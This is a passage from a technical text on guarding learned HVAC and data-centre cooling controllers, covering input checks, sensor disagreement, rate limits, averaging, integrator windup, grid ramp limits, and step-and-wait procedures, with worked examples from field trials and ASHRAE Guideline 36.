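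Implausible readings can do lasting damage if the controller learns from them. The hotel system's forecasting model takes a learning step every five minutes, so it also learns from bad readings. Ali and colleagues added five gates that fill in missing readings, clip temperatures to physically possible ranges, remove corrupt numbers, cap the size of each learning step, and protect the saved model. In a replay of the hotel's records, the forecasts settled within one, five and nine cycles after three brief spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C. But a wrong reading inside the plausible range still passes all the gates and distorts the forecast once. Clipping can also hide a sensor fault by turning a reading of 80 °C into a more plausible 50 °C, so a guard that clips a reading should also flag the sensor as suspect.

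### Two sensors and a 47 °F setpoint

None of these checks detects a sensor that responds normally but is off by a constant amount. In the Indiana house, the controllers used a sensor in the return air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often reached its target and stopped the heat pump earlier than the controllers had planned, which made energy use lower than predicted and biased the learning data.

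A more troubling case from the 2022 trials involved two water temperature sensors that should have roughly agreed. One was in the common supply pipe, and the limit of 45 °F applied to its reading. The other was inside the chiller, which used it to hold the water leaving the machine at the setpoint. The chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher, so with a setpoint of 45 °F the supply sensor showed only 43 °F. The learned controller picked up this pattern from the data and sent a setpoint of 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that the controller discovered, since warmer water takes less energy to produce.

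It is an improvement if the supply sensor is right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is right. If the chiller's sensor is accurate, the water in the pipe is at 47 °F, 2 °F over the limit, while every log shows the limit met. The learned controller can't tell these situations apart because the data look the same in both. A fixed limit of 45 °F on the setpoint would have covered both, but the command range at one of the sites went up to 52 °F.

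Repairing the fault can also cause trouble. If the supply sensor is right and a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, the 47 °F setpoint will produce water at 47 °F, and the controller will break its limit until it learns the new relationship. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, but they used all the data collected up to then, most of which would still show the old offset. One such recalibration appears as a large jump in their records. Maintenance staff should tell whoever runs the learned controller before working on a sensor, and the old setpoint limits should apply until the model has learned the new relationship.

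The disagreement is easy to detect. When only one chiller is running, both sensors measure nearly the same water, and the team revealed the drift by plotting their readings against each other at such times. A guard could make the same comparison continuously and raise an alarm when the readings differ by more than, for example, 1 °F. Until someone has checked both sensors against a calibrated thermometer, the guard can apply the limit to the higher reading. Here, that would cap the setpoint at 45 °F, and the plant would lose the 2 °F that the controller had gained.

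## Limiting how fast a command may change

A command can stay within its allowed range and still do harm by changing too suddenly, so a rate limit keeps each change small. For example, if a learned controller sets a room to 20 °C, then 25 °C, then 20 °C again, every setpoint is within range, but the fans and valves have to respond to each jump.

### The formula

The limiter starts from the command now in force, adds the change that the controller requests, and clips twice. With r as the largest permitted step,

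change = max(−r, min(r, request − old command))

new command = max(lowest allowed, min(highest allowed, old command + change)).

In the example room, r is 0.5 °C per decision and the setpoint is 22 °C. If the controller requests 25 °C, the limiter cuts the 3 °C change to 0.5 °C, and the setpoint becomes 22.5 °C. If the controller keeps requesting 25 °C, the setpoint reaches it on the sixth decision, 25 minutes after the first.

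The order of the step and range clips matters when the range can change. If the upper bound is 27 − d, where d is the heat offset, a jump in load can lower it from 25 °C to 22.5 °C. With an old setpoint of 24 °C, the step clip allows nothing below 23.5 °C. Applying the range clip last lowers the new setpoint to 22.5 °C at once, while applying the step clip last leaves it at 23.5 °C, above the bound. Applying the range clip last is usually better, but a faulty load sensor can then change the command abruptly.

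A rate limit protects hardware, gives local controllers time to bring the plant to each new setpoint, and gives people time to react to faults. *SCaLE* (2026) notes that rapid changes in fan speed degrade variable-frequency drives, the electronics that set a motor's speed. Mulayim and colleagues' planning assumed that the heat pump's own controller would track the thermostat setpoint accurately, which is false when the setpoint moves faster than the equipment can follow. Without a rate limit, a faulty controller could move the setpoint from 18 to 25 °C in one command. With a limit of 0.5 °C per decision, the same change takes 14 decisions, the last coming 65 minutes after the first, which leaves time for an alarm and an operator's response.

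The limiter does not judge where a command leads. A bad setpoint still arrives, only later.

### Google's server floor in 2018

The experiment by Lazic and colleagues is old and its linear model is simple by current standards, but the paper sets out its rate limit in full. During exploration, the program changed the fan and valve commands of many dozens of air handling units by a random walk:

new command = max(lowest, min(highest, old command + v)), with v drawn evenly between −Δ and Δ.

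Here Δ is the largest permitted step, with one value for fans and another for valves. The range came from historical data. If no such data exist, the paper suggests starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

A random walk works well with a rate limit because small steps add up. If Δ is the largest change allowed per step, the typical distance from the start after n steps is Δ × √(n/3), ignoring the ends of the range. If Δ is, for illustration, 2 percentage points, three hours of 30-second steps give 2 × √(360/3), or about 22 points. The program gets data from a wide range of conditions, but no single change exceeds 2 points. Picking a new random value between 0 and 100% every 30 seconds would move the equipment by an average of 33 points each time.

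Once exploration ended, the same limit applied inside the optimizer. At each step it planned a sequence of future commands, about 1,200 numbers in all, and wrote each one as

planned command = max(lowest, min(highest, previous command + Δ × tanh(z))).

Because tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, the optimizer could search freely over z, and no plan could contain too large a step. An optimizer that doesn't account for the limit may plan a large change for the last moment, which a guard then cuts down. If the optimizer accounts for the limit, it can start the change earlier. Google's optimizer could do this only for changes it could predict, and it treated server load and water temperature as constant over the plan.

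Lazic and colleagues then compared one day under the learned controller with a week under the local PID controllers. Both regulated the pressure difference between aisles and the temperature of the air leaving each unit relative to the water entering it. The scores below measure fan power and water use, and lower is better. They cover only the times when temperature and pressure were close to target, about 74% of the data from each period.

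| Entering water | Server load (share of maximum) | Local controllers | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The learned controller cost 94% as much to run as the local controllers, and a second version, which controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly, cost 90.7% as much. The realistic saving was therefore 6 to 9%. Later work quotes the overall difference in score, 17.9%, as a cost reduction, but the score squares the commands, so it doesn't measure money. The test was short, and the local controllers held the temperature closer to target and cost less when the water was cool and the load low. The paper reports no run without the rate limit, so the experiment shows that a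 controller can save money under a rate limit, but not what damage the limit prevented.

The evidence is better on how much a rate limit reduces energy savings. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, simulated the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer over a year of recorded conditions. Setting flow and supply temperature freely saved 30.1% of the energy. Limiting changes to 1 °C and 50 kg of water per second in each 10-minute step reduced the saving to 27.8%, about 92% of what it was without the limits.

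The loss is small, probably because little of the saving depends on speed. Frontier's pumps run at fixed settings, about 200 kg/s in winter and 350 to 400 kg/s in summer, and the average flow is 2.9 times the thermally safe minimum. Most of the gain comes from choosing a better flow rate, which a slow controller can also reach. Profit in battery trading does depend on moving quickly, and research cited by Jadhav and Liu found that ramp limits cut that profit by 10 to 35%. Their own model covers only steady-state conditions, so it can't show whether hardware would overheat while the limits slow a change between settings.

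### Limiting compared with averaging

Some systems smooth their commands instead of limiting them. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that ran fans and valves in a Chinese data center during 2024. Every five minutes it sent the average of its latest output and the four before it.

The average changes only because the newest output enters and the oldest leaves, so

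change in command = (newest output − output from five steps ago) ÷ 5.

Fan speeds and valve openings run from 0 to 100%, so the command can change by up to 100 ÷ 5 = 20 percentage points in one step, which is a loose limit. The average also responds slowly. If the output jumps from 0 to 100% and stays there, the valve receives 20, 40, 60, 80 and finally 100%, and the full change takes 20 minutes to reach the valve.

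A limiter set to 20 points per step would produce exactly the same sequence, but the two treat other requests differently:

| Controller's output | Limiter, 20 points per step | Average of five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 5 points and stays there | All 5 points at once | 1 point per step, complete after 20 minutes |
| One stray value of 100% among zeros | 20% for one step | 20% for five steps |
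| Alternates between 45% and 55% | Passes unchanged | Alternates between 49% and 51% |

Averaging therefore suits a jittery controller, while a limiter suits one that is normally steady but might make a large mistake. An engineer can use both, applying the limiter last.

Averaging delays urgent commands as much as trivial ones. In the example room, suppose the setpoint has been 24 °C for some time when the load jumps. At the next decision, the controller requests 18 °C, the coldest setting available. The average of one 18 and four 24s is 22.8 °C, and the room warms to 27.11 °C, above its limit. Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in their trial, but a room with less margin would need a way for protective commands to bypass the average.

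### When the limiter causes the breach

A rate limit can itself cause the room to overheat. In the earlier case, where the load jumps just after a decision and the setpoint is 24 °C, the room reaches 26.98 °C before the controller can act again.

The controller requests much colder air, but the limiter allows only 0.5 °C per step in either direction:

| Minutes after the jump | Room temperature | New setpoint | Room now heads for |
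|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.98 °C | 23.5 °C | 28.0 °C |
| 10 | 27.38 °C | 23.0 °C | 27.5 °C |
| 15 | 27.43 °C | 22.5 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 20 | 27.26 °C | 22.0 °C | 26.5 °C |
| 25 | 26.96 °C | | |

The room passes 27 °C a few seconds after the first decision and stays above it for about 19 minutes, until just after the 24-minute mark, with a peak of 27.43 °C. This happens even though the controller does everything right and the plant has plenty of cooling in reserve.

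If the limit instead allows a change of 1.5 °C per step toward more cooling, the first command goes straight to 22.5 °C. The room temperature then moves toward 27 °C and is 26.99 °C after another five minutes. There is no breach, and the next command can restore some margin.

This gives a rule for the protective direction. To stop the rise, a command has to bring the sum of setpoint and offset down to the limit. If the room is already close to the limit when the controller acts, a single command has to do it, so

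cooling step ≥ setpoint before the jump + worst offset − limit = 24 + 4.5 − 27 = 1.5 °C.

No disturbance in this room requires the setpoint to rise quickly. A slow return from 22.5 to 24 °C takes three decisions at 0.5 °C each and wastes a little energy. Lowering the setpoint, which protects the room, therefore needs the looser limit, and raising it to save energy can have the tighter one.

Running the room colder is the other way to avoid the breach, and it shows what a tight limit costs. For each cooling step, there is a warmest starting setpoint from which the room survives the load jump:

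| Largest cooling step | Breach when starting at 24 °C | Warmest safe starting setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 19 minutes, peak 27.43 °C | 23.5 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 8 minutes, peak 27.19 °C | 23.8 °C |
| 1.5 °C | None | 24.0 °C |

Going beyond 1.5 °C gains almost nothing, because the five-minute wait for the next decision has then become the bottleneck.

Unequal limits on upward and downward steps bias the average setpoint when requests are noisy. Suppose the controller alternates between requesting 22.5 and 24 °C, an average of 23.25 °C. With steps limited to 1.5 °C down and 0.5 °C up, the setpoint alternates between 22.5 and 23 °C and averages 22.75 °C. The room runs half a degree colder than the average request. This error is on the safe side, but it uses more energy, which can make actual savings fall short of predicted savings.

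Some disturbances are too fast to handle by adjusting the rate limit. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the combined delay of sensor, computation and valve movement in liquid cooling at 30 to 50 seconds, while a job that runs an AI model can reach full power in 2 seconds. With a 40-second delay, a conventional controller often exceeded its 78 °C temperature limit. A looser rate limit would not have helped, because the controller acted only after the temperature had risen. The paper's alternative opens the valves when the job scheduler announces a job, before the heat arrives, and it stayed under 78 °C.

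### When faster cooling is the wrong response

The rule requires knowing which direction is protective, which depends on the hazard. In a heated house in winter, the protective direction is upward. Some plants have hazards in both directions, and a fast move away from one can lead into the other.

Condensation, for example, depends on how cold the coolant gets, not how quickly it gets there. Air at 24 °C and 50% relative humidity leaves water on any surface colder than about 13 °C, so a fast drop in coolant temperature could wet the pipes inside a server rack. A lower limit on the commanded temperature, set a few degrees above the dew point, deals with this and still allows fast cooling down to that limit. The same applies to overcooling in general.

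Pressure shocks do depend on speed. When a valve suddenly stops moving water, the pressure rises by roughly

water density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed.

For water moving at 1 m/s in a steel pipe, that is about 1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1.2 million pascals, or 12 bar, which can burst fittings. The pressure rises this much if the valve closes before the pressure wave travels to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes about 0.2 seconds in 100 meters of pipe. A guard that acts every five minutes is too slow to control this. The valve's motor has to be slow enough by itself, and a reviewer should check its travel time instead of relying on the guard's rate limit.

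If many units share one water loop and all open their valves at once for fast cooling, the pressure in the loop drops and the units farthest from the pump may receive less water than before. The looser limit then also needs a cap on the total change across all the units.

### Lag, oscillation and windup

A rate limit delays commands, and the delay grows with the size of the request. Suppose a controller requests a setpoint that swings 2 °C above and below its average once an hour. At 0.5 °C per five minutes, the setpoint can travel only 3 °C in each half hour, so it swings 1.5 °C each way. It also runs late, because it keeps moving in the old direction until the request crosses it. If the limiter is active throughout the cycle and the five-minute steps are treated as continuous movement, the delay is

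period × arccos(actual swing ÷ requested swing) ÷ 360°,

which here is 60 × arccos(1.5 ÷ 2) ÷ 360°, or 6.9 minutes. If the requested swing doubles to 4 °C, the setpoint still moves only 1.5 °C each way, but the delay grows to 11.3 minutes. A controller that responds to a sluggish plant by asking for more makes the plant more sluggish still, and its corrections start to arrive when the room already needs the opposite. That is how a rate limit can cause oscillation.

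*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigators SHK, describes an extreme case, the crash of a JAS 39 Gripen fighter at a festival in Stockholm in August 1993. The aircraft was aerodynamically unstable, so its computer constantly moved the control surfaces to keep it steady, and the pilot's commands used the same surfaces. Coming out of a slow turn, the pilot briefly pushed the stick fully to the right. The surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the delay between the stick's movement and the aircraft's response grew. The pilot's corrections took effect late and made the next swing larger. Within about 2.5 seconds the nose was pitching too violently for anyone to stop it, and the aircraft stalled. The pilot ejected unhurt.

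The aircraft had a warning for this condition. But engineers had delayed all its warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analyzing how this would affect each one. The pilot saw the warning only after the aircraft had become uncontrollable. SHK also describes simulations by the manufacturer, Saab, in which the aircraft became very hard to control once its control surfaces spent more than about 2% of the task moving at their maximum speed.

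According to FlightGlobal, Saab's new software had 11 filters that limited the pilot's inputs as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, and it removed the delay when the pilot quickly reversed direction. The software now applied the limit before sending commands to the surfaces, so it no longer commanded movements that the hardware could not deliver.

A server room is stable without a controller and responds over minutes, so its temperature will not run away in seconds. But the delay grows by the same arithmetic, and two of the lessons still apply. The share of time a limiter is active is worth recording, because even a small share can mean trouble. A general false-alarm filter should not delay the alarm for a saturated limiter.

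Windup is a related fault in controllers that add up past errors, as the integral part of a PID controller does. While a limiter holds the command back, the error persists and the sum keeps growing. When the plant recovers, the accumulated sum keeps pushing the command in the same direction until errors of the opposite sign reduce it.

The example room shows the effect. Suppose a conventional controller aims for a room temperature of 26 °C and requests

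setpoint = 24 − error − 0.6 × (sum of all errors so far), where error = y − 26.

After the load jump, the room needs a setpoint of 21.5 °C to return to 26 °C. Without a rate limit, the controller approaches that value smoothly. With a limit of 0.5 °C per step, the room peaks at 27.43 °C as before, and the setpoint reaches 21.5 °C after 25 minutes. By then the sum of errors is so large that the formula gives 19.4 °C, so the setpoint keeps falling, to 20.4 °C. 45 minutes after the jump, the room has dropped to 25.4 °C, which is 0.6 °C below target.

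The cure is to calculate each request from the command the plant actually received:

setpoint = last setpoint sent − change in error − 0.6 × error.

Without a limiter, the two formulas are equivalent. With one, the second formula cannot build up a backlog, and the setpoint settles at 21.5 °C without going below it. The peak stays at 27.43 °C because the limit still applies. Existing plants are worth checking for this backlog. For example, the conventional controller in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* clips its output to the valve's range, but nothing in its formula stops the sum from growing while the output is clipped.

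Even a learned policy with no explicit sum can develop the same fault if it has memory and sees its own requests instead of the commands the limiter sent. Giving it the sent command as an input usually prevents this. The problem hardly arose in the Google experiment because the optimizer planned every step from the previous command and within the limit.

### Ramp limits in power systems

Power engineers call a rate limit a ramp limit. Generators have ramp limits because thick metal parts, such as those in a steam turbine, heat unevenly and crack if output rises too fast. Grid operators now want similar limits for large consumers, especially data centers, where thousands of processors can start or stop working at the same time.

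California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), published in June by the state's main grid operator, would cap the change in a large load at 20 MW per minute, averaged over any 10 minutes. The proposal gives two reasons. Operators would otherwise have to keep more generation in reserve to balance sudden changes, and large swings in grid frequency would make generators respond more often, which wears them out. It also lists what others require or have proposed:

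| Grid or company | Over minutes | Over seconds |
|---|---|---|
| California (proposed) | 20 MW per minute | Not yet decided |
| ERCOT, Texas | 20 MW per minute | 10 MW in 5 seconds (proposed) |
| Southern Company | 20 MW per minute | 10 MW in 4 to 6 seconds |
| ATC, upper Midwest | 30 MW per minute, for changes above 50 MW | 25 MW in 5 seconds |
| AESO, Alberta | 10 MW per minute | None listed |

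The second column of limits is there because a limit on the average rate can still allow a sudden jump. For example, a load that rises by 200 MW in one second and then stays flat for ten minutes meets a limit of 20 MW per minute averaged over ten minutes. Any rate limit therefore needs a stated time window, and sometimes two.

The Californian limit covers normal operation, including restarts after an outage, but exempts automatic fault responses that protect equipment. The looser limit for cooling follows the same principle.

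A fixed limit also constrains large sites more than small ones. In comments that Ontario's grid operator published in July (IESO, 2026), the engineering firm BBA objected to a draft rule of 20 MW per minute for every project of 10 MW or more, and asked for tiers by size and voltage. Under the draft rule, a 20 MW facility could go from idle to full power in one minute, while a 500 MW campus would need 25. BBA's objection is stronger if proving compliance costs small and large sites about the same.

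Ramp limits do not stop repeated swings, which is why ESIG (2026), an association of power system specialists, groups ramp rates with variability and cycling. Regular rises and falls can set off oscillations between distant parts of a grid even when each one is modest. Similarly, a cooling setpoint that goes up 0.5 °C and down 0.5 °C every five minutes stays within the ramp limit all day, and only a required wait between changes would slow the cycling.

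A ramp limit on electricity does not protect the cooling either. At 20 MW per minute, a 100 MW data center can go from half load to full load in two and a half minutes, half the decision interval in the example room.

### Choosing the number

There is no standard value for cooling, but an engineer can work one out from the plant:

1. Find the floor. The smallest useful step is the smallest change the equipment accepts. The thermostat in the Indiana house took setpoints only in steps of 0.5 °C. If a limiter there allowed 0.2 °C per step, a setpoint of 20 °C would become 20.2 °C, round back to 20 °C and never move. Either the limit must be at least 0.5 °C, or the limiter must remember the unrounded value.
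2. Find the ceiling. Manufacturers may state how fast a valve, fan or chiller can change without extra wear. Where they don't, records of the conventional controller show what the equipment has tolerated so far.
3. Set the protective direction from the worst credible disturbance, using the rule above, and then calculate the temperatures step by step to check it. If the result is above the ceiling, the plant can't react fast enough, and the remedy is a more cautious setpoint or advance notice of the load.
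4. Set the energy-saving direction from the time people need. If operators take 20 minutes to notice a fault and step in, and the setpoint may drift by at most 2 °C in that time, then the four changes before they act can be 0.5 °C each.
5. Run old commands through the limiter and count how often it would have acted. If it would have blocked routine changes, it is too tight. If it would never have acted, even in the fastest recorded event, it may still be useful against faults, but the records can't confirm the number.

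For the example room, this gives 1.5 °C per step toward cooling and 0.5 °C toward warming, with 24 °C as the warmest setpoint.

Storing these limits per minute is safer than storing them per step. If someone later shortens the decision interval from five minutes to one but leaves the limit at 0.5 °C per step, the setpoint can rise by 2.5 °C in five minutes, five times as fast as intended. The four changes that were meant to give operators 20 minutes would then give them four minutes.

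## Applying a change in steps and waiting for the plant to settle

A rate limit keeps each change small, but it allows another change before the plant has responded to the last one. The controller can then make several changes before temperature readings show the full effect of the first. A stability period prevents this by making the controller wait after each change until the plant has had time to settle.

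### The procedure

1. Split the requested change into equal steps.
2. Apply one step, and record the readings and the load at that moment.
3. Wait for a minimum period.
4. Test whether the plant has settled.
5. Continue if the goal is still at least a step away, stop if it is within tolerance, and reverse the last step if a reading came too close to a limit or moved the wrong way.

A real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber uses a version with a fixed wait. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let large language models change its setpoints only through a guard, a single program that checks every command. The guard first checks the permitted range and whether a person has recently changed a setting. It then limits the step size, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and enforces a wait between changes. After sending a value, it reads the value back.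 The models brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs, so a controller can still be useful under these restrictions. Every run used the guard, so we can't tell what would have happened without it.

### The example room at two speeds

The example room has settled at 24 °C with a setpoint of 22 °C, and the controller has to bring it to 26 °C. The controller doesn't know the heat offset, so it raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C at a time and watches the thermometer. If it takes a step every five minutes until the reading reaches 26 °C, this happens:

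| Minutes | Reading | New setpoint | Room now heads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 °C | 22.5 °C | 24.5 °C |
| 5 | 24.20 °C | 23.0 °C | 25.0 °C |
| 10 | 24.51 °C | 23.5 °C | 25.5 °C |
| 15 | 24.90 °C | 24.0 °C | 26.0 °C |
| 20 | 25.33 °C | 24.5 °C | 26.5 °C |
| 25 | 25.79 °C | 25.0 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 30 | 26.27 °C | No change | 27.0 °C |

After 15 minutes the setpoint was already correct, but the reading was still 24.9 °C, so the controller took two more steps. The room settled at 27 °C, a degree too warm, which left no margin below the condition limit.

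Now suppose the controller waits 30 minutes after each step and accepts any reading within 0.1 °C of the goal. The readings at the ends of the four waits are 24.48, 24.97, 25.47 and 25.97 °C. The last reading is within the tolerance, so the controller stops after two hours with the setpoint at 24 °C, and the room settles at 26 °C. Without the tolerance, the controller would take an unnecessary fifth step because 25.97 is less than 26.

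Shorter waits trade accuracy for speed:

| Wait after each step | Controller stops after | Final setpoint | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 25.0 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 24.5 °C | 26.5 °C |
| 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 24.0 °C | 26.0 °C |
| 30 minutes | 120 minutes | 24.0 °C | 26.0 °C |

For a plant that responds like this room, the wait is long enough if

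wait ≥ time constant × ln(1 + step ÷ tolerance).

Here that is 10 × ln(1 + 0.5 ÷ 0.1), or 17.9 minutes. A 30-minute wait would still be long enough if the time constant were 16.7 minutes instead of 10.

Larger steps are quicker overall. Two steps of 1 °C take 48 minutes, with a 24-minute wait for each, while four steps of 0.5 °C take 72 minutes. But a single 1 °C step can carry the room up to 1 °C past the goal. A slow change, however, keeps the room colder than necessary for two hours, and the weather or the server load may change before the controller has finished.

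### Testing whether the plant has settled

A fixed timer has to allow for the plant's slowest response, so it usually wastes time. A test can end the wait earlier. One that works for the example room requires all of the following:

- At least 10 minutes have passed since the step.
- The highest and lowest readings of the last 10 minutes differ by no more than 0.15 °C, which is an average slope of at most 0.015 °C per minute.
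- No alarm is active.
- The heat offset, estimated from the servers' power draw, has changed by no more than 0.1 °C since the step.

If the guard checks every five minutes, the room passes the check 20 minutes after each step, and the controller finishes in 80 minutes instead of 120.

The minimum wait is easy to forget, but it is needed because the reading is flat just after a step, before the sensor registers the change, as well as once the plant has settled. If the window used to check for a flat reading is ten minutes long and the change also takes ten minutes to reach the sensor, the minimum wait should be 20 minutes, so that the window contains only readings that the step could have affected.

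The right slope threshold depends on how slowly the plant responds. In a simple plant, the distance still to go is the slope multiplied by the time constant. At a slope of 0.01 °C per minute, the example room has 0.1 °C left to go. If a dirty coil doubles the time constant to 20 minutes, the same slope leaves 0.2 °C to go. The test then passes too early, the controller takes an extra step, and the room settles at 26.5 °C. The 30-minute timer would fail in the same way. An engineer should therefore set either one for the slowest response the plant could plausibly have.

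The choice of readings also matters. *Design of a steady-state detector for fault detection and diagnosis*, by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, describes a test for a home air conditioner based on the standard deviations of seven measurements over a moving window. Two of the seven, both describing the state of the refrigerant, were enough to tell when the machine had settled after starting up, but the same two wrongly indicated a steady state while the indoor temperature was changing. A test validated only on start-ups may not work for other disturbances.

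A timer always ends, and sensor noise doesn't affect it. Testing whether the plant has settled adapts the wait to the plant, but the test can pass too early or never pass. It is best to use both, so that the controller waits for a minimum time before it applies the test. If the test still hasn't passed after a maximum wait, the controller may not take another step forward.

### Steps and waits in conventional plants

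Building engineers have used small steps and waits for decades. ASHRAE's Guideline 36 contains a method called trim and respond, which lowers a setpoint a little at a time until rooms complain, then raises it quickly. ASHRAE (2019) gives an example for a supply fan that keeps the air in the ducts under pressure. Each room has a damper, and a damper that is more than 95% open counts as a request for more pressure until it closes to below 85%. Starting five minutes after the fan comes on, the logic acts every two minutes:

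- With two requests or fewer, it lowers the pressure setpoint by 10 pascals.
- With more than two, it raises the setpoint by 15 pascals for each extra request, up to 37 pascals.

So three requests raise the setpoint by 15 pascals. Six would raise it by 4 × 15 = 60 pascals, but the cap limits the increase to 37. Like the unequal rate limits in the example room, this lets the setpoint move faster in the protective direction than in the energy-saving one.

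In the example, the controller ignores the first two requests so that one or two problem rooms can't determine the setpoint for the whole system. Since a revision by ASHRAE (2024), designers choose that number for each application, because a single fixed value did not suit many of them. Trim and respond doesn't check whether the plant has settled and never stops stepping, so its setpoint normally drifts up and down in slow cycles. This is acceptable for duct pressure but would be a poor way to hold a room just below its limit.

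Chillers need longer waits because each change is large. Guideline 36 calls each permitted combination of running chillers a stage, and every stage has to run for at least 15 minutes. The plant moves up a stage if the load has been above a threshold for 15 minutes and is not falling by more than 2.5% per minute, averaged over five minutes. The second condition avoids starting a chiller for a load that is already dropping quickly. After each stage change, all the timers restart. The control system also freezes its load estimate for at least 15 minutes, because the flow and temperature readings it uses are unreliable while a chiller is starting.

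A stage change is itself a series of steps and waits. In one common arrangement, the control system commands the running chillers to cut their load to 75% of its current level, then waits up to five minutes for the load to drop below 80%. It next adjusts the minimum water flow, waits a minute for the loop to stabilize, starts or speeds up a condenser pump, and waits about another 30 seconds. Finally, it slowly opens the new chiller's valve and starts the chiller. ASHRAE explains that without these steps, a sudden change in flow or load could trip the chillers already running.

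Waits can also be too long. Guideline 36 used to require 15 minutes between stages for groups of fans working in parallel, so a system with many stages could take hours to bring on enough stages. In February 2026, ASHRAE (2026) cut the delay to five minutes after the shorter delay proved stable in tests in multiple buildings.

Another option is to scale the wait to the size of the change. OpenModelica's *Calculate a time-delay period after change in set point* (2025) implements a Guideline 36 rule that suppresses a room's temperature alarms after a setpoint change. The suppression lasts 18 minutes per °C of difference between the room's temperature and its new setpoint, up to two hours. For cooling requests, the delay is 9 minutes per °C, up to 30 minutes. In the example room, the necessary wait grows more slowly than the step, from about 18 minutes for 0.5 °C to about 30 minutes for 2 °C.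 A proportional rule tuned on small steps would therefore make the wait after large steps longer than necessary.

### Dead bands and minimum times

A dead band is a gap between the threshold that switches equipment on and the one that switches it off. One control model in OpenModelica starts a second chiller when the load exceeds 80% of one chiller's capacity and stops it when the load falls below 60%. With two 200-ton chillers, the second starts above 160 tons and stops below 120 tons, and between those loads it stays on or off as it was (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW).

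Guideline 36 omits the dead band for some chillers. In its example, the second chiller switches on and off at the same load, 160 tons. ASHRAE considers this acceptable because stages have minimum running times and the load in most buildings rises or falls for hours before reversing. If the load instead alternated all day between half an hour at 170 tons and half an hour at 150, the second chiller would start once an hour. With a dead band from 120 to 160 tons, it would start once and keep running. For pumps, ASHRAE (2024) notes that designers can set the switch-off point slightly below the switch-on point to prevent cycling.

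Minimum on and off times limit cycling whatever the load does. They range from five minutes between starts, in Trane's compressor timers, to 15 minutes off before a machine counts as available again, the default in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Package of sequences for equipment staging and rotation*. Most plants need both a dead band, which prevents unnecessary starts when the load varies slightly, and a minimum time, which protects the motor when the load swings widely.

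### One chiller change every two hours

The building trials that Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 had a much longer minimum. To prevent frequent cycling, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the controller therefore had to know whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours.

The learned model couldn't be used to answer that question because it forecast only 15 minutes ahead, or three decisions, while the two-hour lock covered 24 decisions. Fifteen minutes was long enough for the other commands, whose effects appeared within 5 to 15 minutes, but far too short for the number of chillers, which could look right when chosen and be wrong an hour later. In the data from one range of mild outdoor conditions, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons but less at about 800.

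Luo and colleagues therefore split the controller into two levels. The upper level used hand-written rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to choose a safe number of chillers. It passed that number to the learned model, which chose the remaining settings every five minutes. The trial excluded another slow decision, the order in which chillers took turns running. That order could change only every few weeks, and the chillers had to share the running time evenly over a similar period.

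The alternative, a model that could predict two hours ahead, would have needed a forecast of the building's load and many examples of chiller changes, but a two-hour lock allows at most 12 changes a day. The hand-written rules were a reasonable choice with so little data, though they kept the model from finding better chiller counts. A reviewer of another system can compare the longest time a command stays locked in with how far ahead the controller predicts. If the lock is longer, another layer should choose that command.

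### Re-planning instead of waiting

Model-predictive control sends only the first command of each plan, then plans again without waiting for the plant to settle. It can do this because its model accounts for earlier commands whose effects haven't appeared yet.

With a correct model of the example room, a controller would calculate 26 − 2 = 24 °C and send that setpoint at once. The room would reach 25.9 °C in half an hour instead of two hours. Suppose the heat offset rises from 2 to 3 °C just as the controller sends the setpoint. After five minutes the model predicts 24.79 °C, but the thermometer reads 25.18 °C. An extra degree of offset would cause that 0.39 °C difference in five minutes, so the controller lowers the setpoint to 23 °C, at a time when the stepwise procedure would still be in its first wait.

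The drawback is that the controller has to rely on its model, and a model can fit past data well and still recommend the wrong setpoint. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) trained two kinds of neural network model on data from a simulated chemical plant. Both predicted the plant's measurements accurately, but at the operating points that the models predicted would be best, the plant lost close to 30% of its profit in the worst case for one kind and over 50% for the other. A stepwise procedure relies less on the model because it measures the effect of each step on the plant itself.

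Whether to wait for the plant to settle depends mainly on how fast disturbances change compared with how fast the plant settles. Chemical plants have long used a slow method in which an optimizer sends setpoints, waits for a steady state, updates its model and repeats. Dake and colleagues note that the waits limit this method, and that the algorithms that detect steady states are fragile and need careful tuning. Newer methods avoid the wait by updating the model while the plant is still moving. Even so, a steady-state optimizer is preferable when disturbances are slow compared with settling, because it needs less computation.

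An engineer can also combine the two. The controller re-plans every few minutes within a narrow range of setpoints, and the guard moves that range in steps, waiting after each one.

### Plants that never settle

A settling test can block a controller indefinitely. Suppose server activity makes the heat offset in the example room alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 °C every ten minutes. The room temperature then swings by 0.46 °C, and no ten-minute window meets the 0.15 °C requirement.

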